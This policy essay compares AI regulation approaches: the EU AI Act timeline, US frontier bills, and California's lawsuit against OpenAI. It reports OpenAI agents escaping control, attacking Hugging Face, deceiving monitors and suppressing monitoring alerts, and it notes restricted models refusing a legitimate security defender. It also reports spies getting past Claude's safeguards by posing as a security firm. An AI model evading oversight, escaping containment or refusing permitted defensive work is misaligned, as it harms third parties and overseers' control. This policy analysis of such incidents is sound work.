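| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; the Commission can fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for intimate images without consent and for child abuse images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
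| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The EU's duties on the most powerful models are already enforceable, while its main rules against biased hiring tools and faulty risk scores will not apply for another year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, so the order does not seem to reflect a judgment that frontier risk is more urgent. The Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

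This counts against the argument that governments should deal with present harms first because they know how to. Everyone can agree that a hiring program should not discriminate, but a company also needs to know which test to run and what result is good enough. The frontier duties were not delayed, partly because the Commission relied on the Code of Practice and has not yet asked for formal standards for general-purpose models. That was quicker, but it leaves companies and regulators less certain about what the law requires.

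Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains from the opposite side. She thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while Brussels bought itself time. People who want strict rules and people who want lighter ones can therefore both be unhappy with the delay. (Existing European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply in the meantime.)

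Legislators can respond fairly quickly to a new present harm, as an EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 shows. Less than a year after Grok began undressing people in photographs, the EU prohibited supplying systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also prohibited supplying systems that predictably make such images if the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Companies can still develop models capable of making these images, so the law targets what they let people do with the models.

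The ban covers only realistic images of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. The explanatory text excludes partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. Many Grok users asked it to put women in bikinis, and the ban would probably still allow much of what it produced.

### From Paris to the White House

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments jointly warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

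There is little sign that efforts to address present harms benefited from this turn, though critics of extinction warnings might have expected them to. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help victims of AI sue for damages. The Commission said that legislators could not agree on the directive, so the timing may be a coincidence. That week Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias. The agenda moved from existential risk mainly to economic growth. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the "AI Impact Summit".

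In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later, his administration is in effect deciding which advanced models companies may release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because the administration can change either policy without a vote in Congress, companies and the public can rely on these policies less than on a statute.

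### What Congress is considering

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 17 September 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Five proposals get much of the attention, and each is based on a different view of the main danger.

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act treat the danger mainly as a lack of information. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The first version provided for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with uniform national rules to avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Her version would create a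 regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as would the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, but hers is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. That makes sense if the worst danger begins when the public, including criminals and hostile states, gets access. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, focuses more on dangers that arise inside the company. It would place government evaluators there, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

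The AI Kill Switch Act addresses stopping an AI system that is already running. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A ban like this makes most sense if no test or safeguard can be trusted. Critics object especially to the ban on systems with precursor traits, and the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that exists today.

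All five deal mainly with frontier systems and would do little for a wrongly rejected job applicant. This is partly because the summer's incidents were still fresh. It may also be because states and courts already had ways to address many present harms, while few governments had a way to deal with an unreleased model that attacks another company.

### What each approach would have required before July

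The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these approaches because OpenAI had warnings it could have acted on. One was a monitoring alert on 27 June, 11 days before the agents set up the message board that led to the attack.

Of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and both that law and New York's take effect in January 2027. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a plan covering the risks of using its own models internally. It also required large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they made of those risks. It did not require a particular kind of sandbox or a pause after an alert.

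OpenAI probably did not have to report the early signs either, because nobody had been hurt. A lawyer could try to fit them into the category for deceptive models, but OpenAI could answer that an alert in a hacking test did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until three weeks after the attack. Those duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the duties may not have covered it.

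If the alert on 27 June had counted as a reportable incident, the report would have been due on 12 July under SB 53, after the agents had begun to organise. The law gives companies 15 days, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). New York's limit is 72 hours, so the report would have been due there on 30 June, eight days before the message board appeared. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, also had a 72-hour limit and covered more kinds of incident, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even with an early report, an official would have had to read it, understand it better than OpenAI's own managers did, and persuade the company to stop.

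#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, using laws not written for AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. The traditional example is a factory that pollutes a river.

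Bonta calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and contrasts this with "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). On this theory, OpenAI already had a duty in June to test dangerous things with proper safeguards, as a maker of cars or toys must. It could have met that duty by properly cutting the test computers off from the internet, or by stopping the runs when the alert came. The law did not spell out either step in advance, which is the main weakness of relying on lawsuits. A court decides what was reasonable after the damage, so its decision guides only later companies.

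The suit also alleges deception. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these cases public. If this is correct, about two-thirds of OpenAI's incidents were missing from the public record. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and OpenAI has not yet presented its case in court. In a statement, the company objected that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

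The law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total for both defendants would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million users in California, the total would be $2.5 billion for one defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, which could matter more than the fine.

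People who favour licensing treat the same event as a sign of dangerous capability. The two readings are less opposed than Bonta's remark suggests, because a company can be careless with models that are also getting harder to control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the complaint as accusing the company of developing "dangerous models" that deceive their monitors. The complaint also cites a report from October in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts. But the remedies differ, because better isolation would address the carelessness and might not contain the models for long.

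#### Licences, inspectors and bans

A licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it applies before release and OpenAI was not planning to release the research model. The public model that took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running with some of its safeguards off, so a regulator who approved the public version would have learned little about how the model behaved in July. Licensing also depends on measuring dangerous abilities, and OpenAI was measuring them when its agents escaped. A law that required more such tests without rules for running them safely could cause more accidents.

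The SAFE AI Act comes closer. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have seen the alert in June and taken it more seriously than the staff who advised that the run could continue, or they might have made the same mistake. Afterwards, the liability rule would have given Hugging Face a direct claim without a long argument about what OpenAI could have foreseen.

A shutdown rule would have added little, since OpenAI could switch the research model off and did so once it understood what had happened. The problem was that OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. A pause on advanced development, if Congress had passed it early enough, would have prevented the break-in because the model would not have been built. It would also have prevented whatever useful work that model and others like it might do, and one recoverable break-in is not enough to justify losing that work.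 People who support a pause are thinking of a later accident that nobody can recover from.

None of these proposals was law in July, so it would be unfair to say they failed. The comparison suggests that rules for internal testing would have helped more than rules for release. Requiring isolated networks, live monitoring and a pause after a serious alert is also much less controversial than requiring a licence.

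### Measures that serve both concerns

Attorneys general have already applied the same legal theories to both problems. In June 2026, five months before California's suit, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including negligence, product liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. California also alleges deception and public nuisance, but its case concerns agents in a laboratory rather than a product used by children. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over chatbots, so most of this litigation is still about present harm.

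Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm, including kinds that legislators have not thought of. It works best when the harm is large enough to sue over and the company can afford the damages. A company owes nothing for a near miss, and none could pay for a disaster that did trillions of dollars of damage. Liability is therefore well suited to chatbot injuries and to break-ins like the one in July, but not to permanent loss of control, after which there might be no courts to hear a claim.

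Incident reporting would also help with both present harms and loss of control, but current rules divide it. In California, chatbot companies will report the number of crisis referrals to one office, while frontier developers report catastrophic incidents to another. A broader duty could cover any event in which an AI system seriously injured someone or accessed computers without permission. Under such a duty, regulators would have caught the early signs at OpenAI, and they might learn about many chatbot injuries that now become known only through lawsuits. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

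California exempts incident reports by frontier developers from its public records law. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps details of security flaws from attackers. But a confidential report does not help a parent choosing a chatbot or a researcher calculating how often AI agents misbehave. Publishing summaries after a delay, with the technical details removed, would keep most of the benefits of secrecy and give parents and researchers most of the information they need.

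Outside audits are a third shared measure. Illinois will require one every year from January 2028, while New York dropped the idea during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An auditor in Illinois will check that a company complies with the law and follows its own published plan. Such a check would have been useful at OpenAI, where part of the question is whether people acted on warnings. But a company that writes an undemanding plan can pass easily, and an auditor of catastrophic risk has no reason to examine how a chatbot treats teenagers unless the law requires it.

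In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations sent the Senate a letter asking it to fix the first of these weaknesses. They want binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies", mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which mostly work on present harms to consumers and children, signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The coalition is good evidence that people with different fears can support the same law. But the signatories still had to choose what to ask for first, and they listed safety rules for children's chatbots among the further measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

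### Open weights and the cost of restriction

Some measures against dangerous AI make it harder to deal with harm that is already happening. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it defended itself with an open-weight model because restricted American models would not help. To investigate a break-in, a defender often has to show a model the intruder's code and ask how it works. An attacker might send the same request, and a model trained to refuse such requests will refuse the defender too.

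The case for restricting open-weight models is also serious. OpenAI was able to shut down its research model because it controlled every copy. If the weights had been public, anyone could have kept running the model, removed its safeguards and directed it at new targets, and no regulator could have recalled it. A licensing law might reasonably let a company offer a capable model through its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights.

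One successful defence doesn't show that open models do more good than harm, since attackers can download them too. But restricting models doesn't reliably prevent attacks either. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 got past the safeguards on Claude, a restricted model, by posing as a security firm. Restrictions also stopped a defender in July. Lawmakers who consider only the attacks a law might prevent would overlook the harm of blocking defenders.

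Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to give trusted defenders access to models without the usual refusals. The vetting would have to happen in advance, because a company can't wait a week for approval while somebody is copying its files. According to California's complaint, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Large banks and hospitals could enrol easily, but small firms like PocketOS, with few security staff and little time for paperwork, would be the most likely to go without help. For them, open-weight models may remain the only kind that don't refuse their requests.
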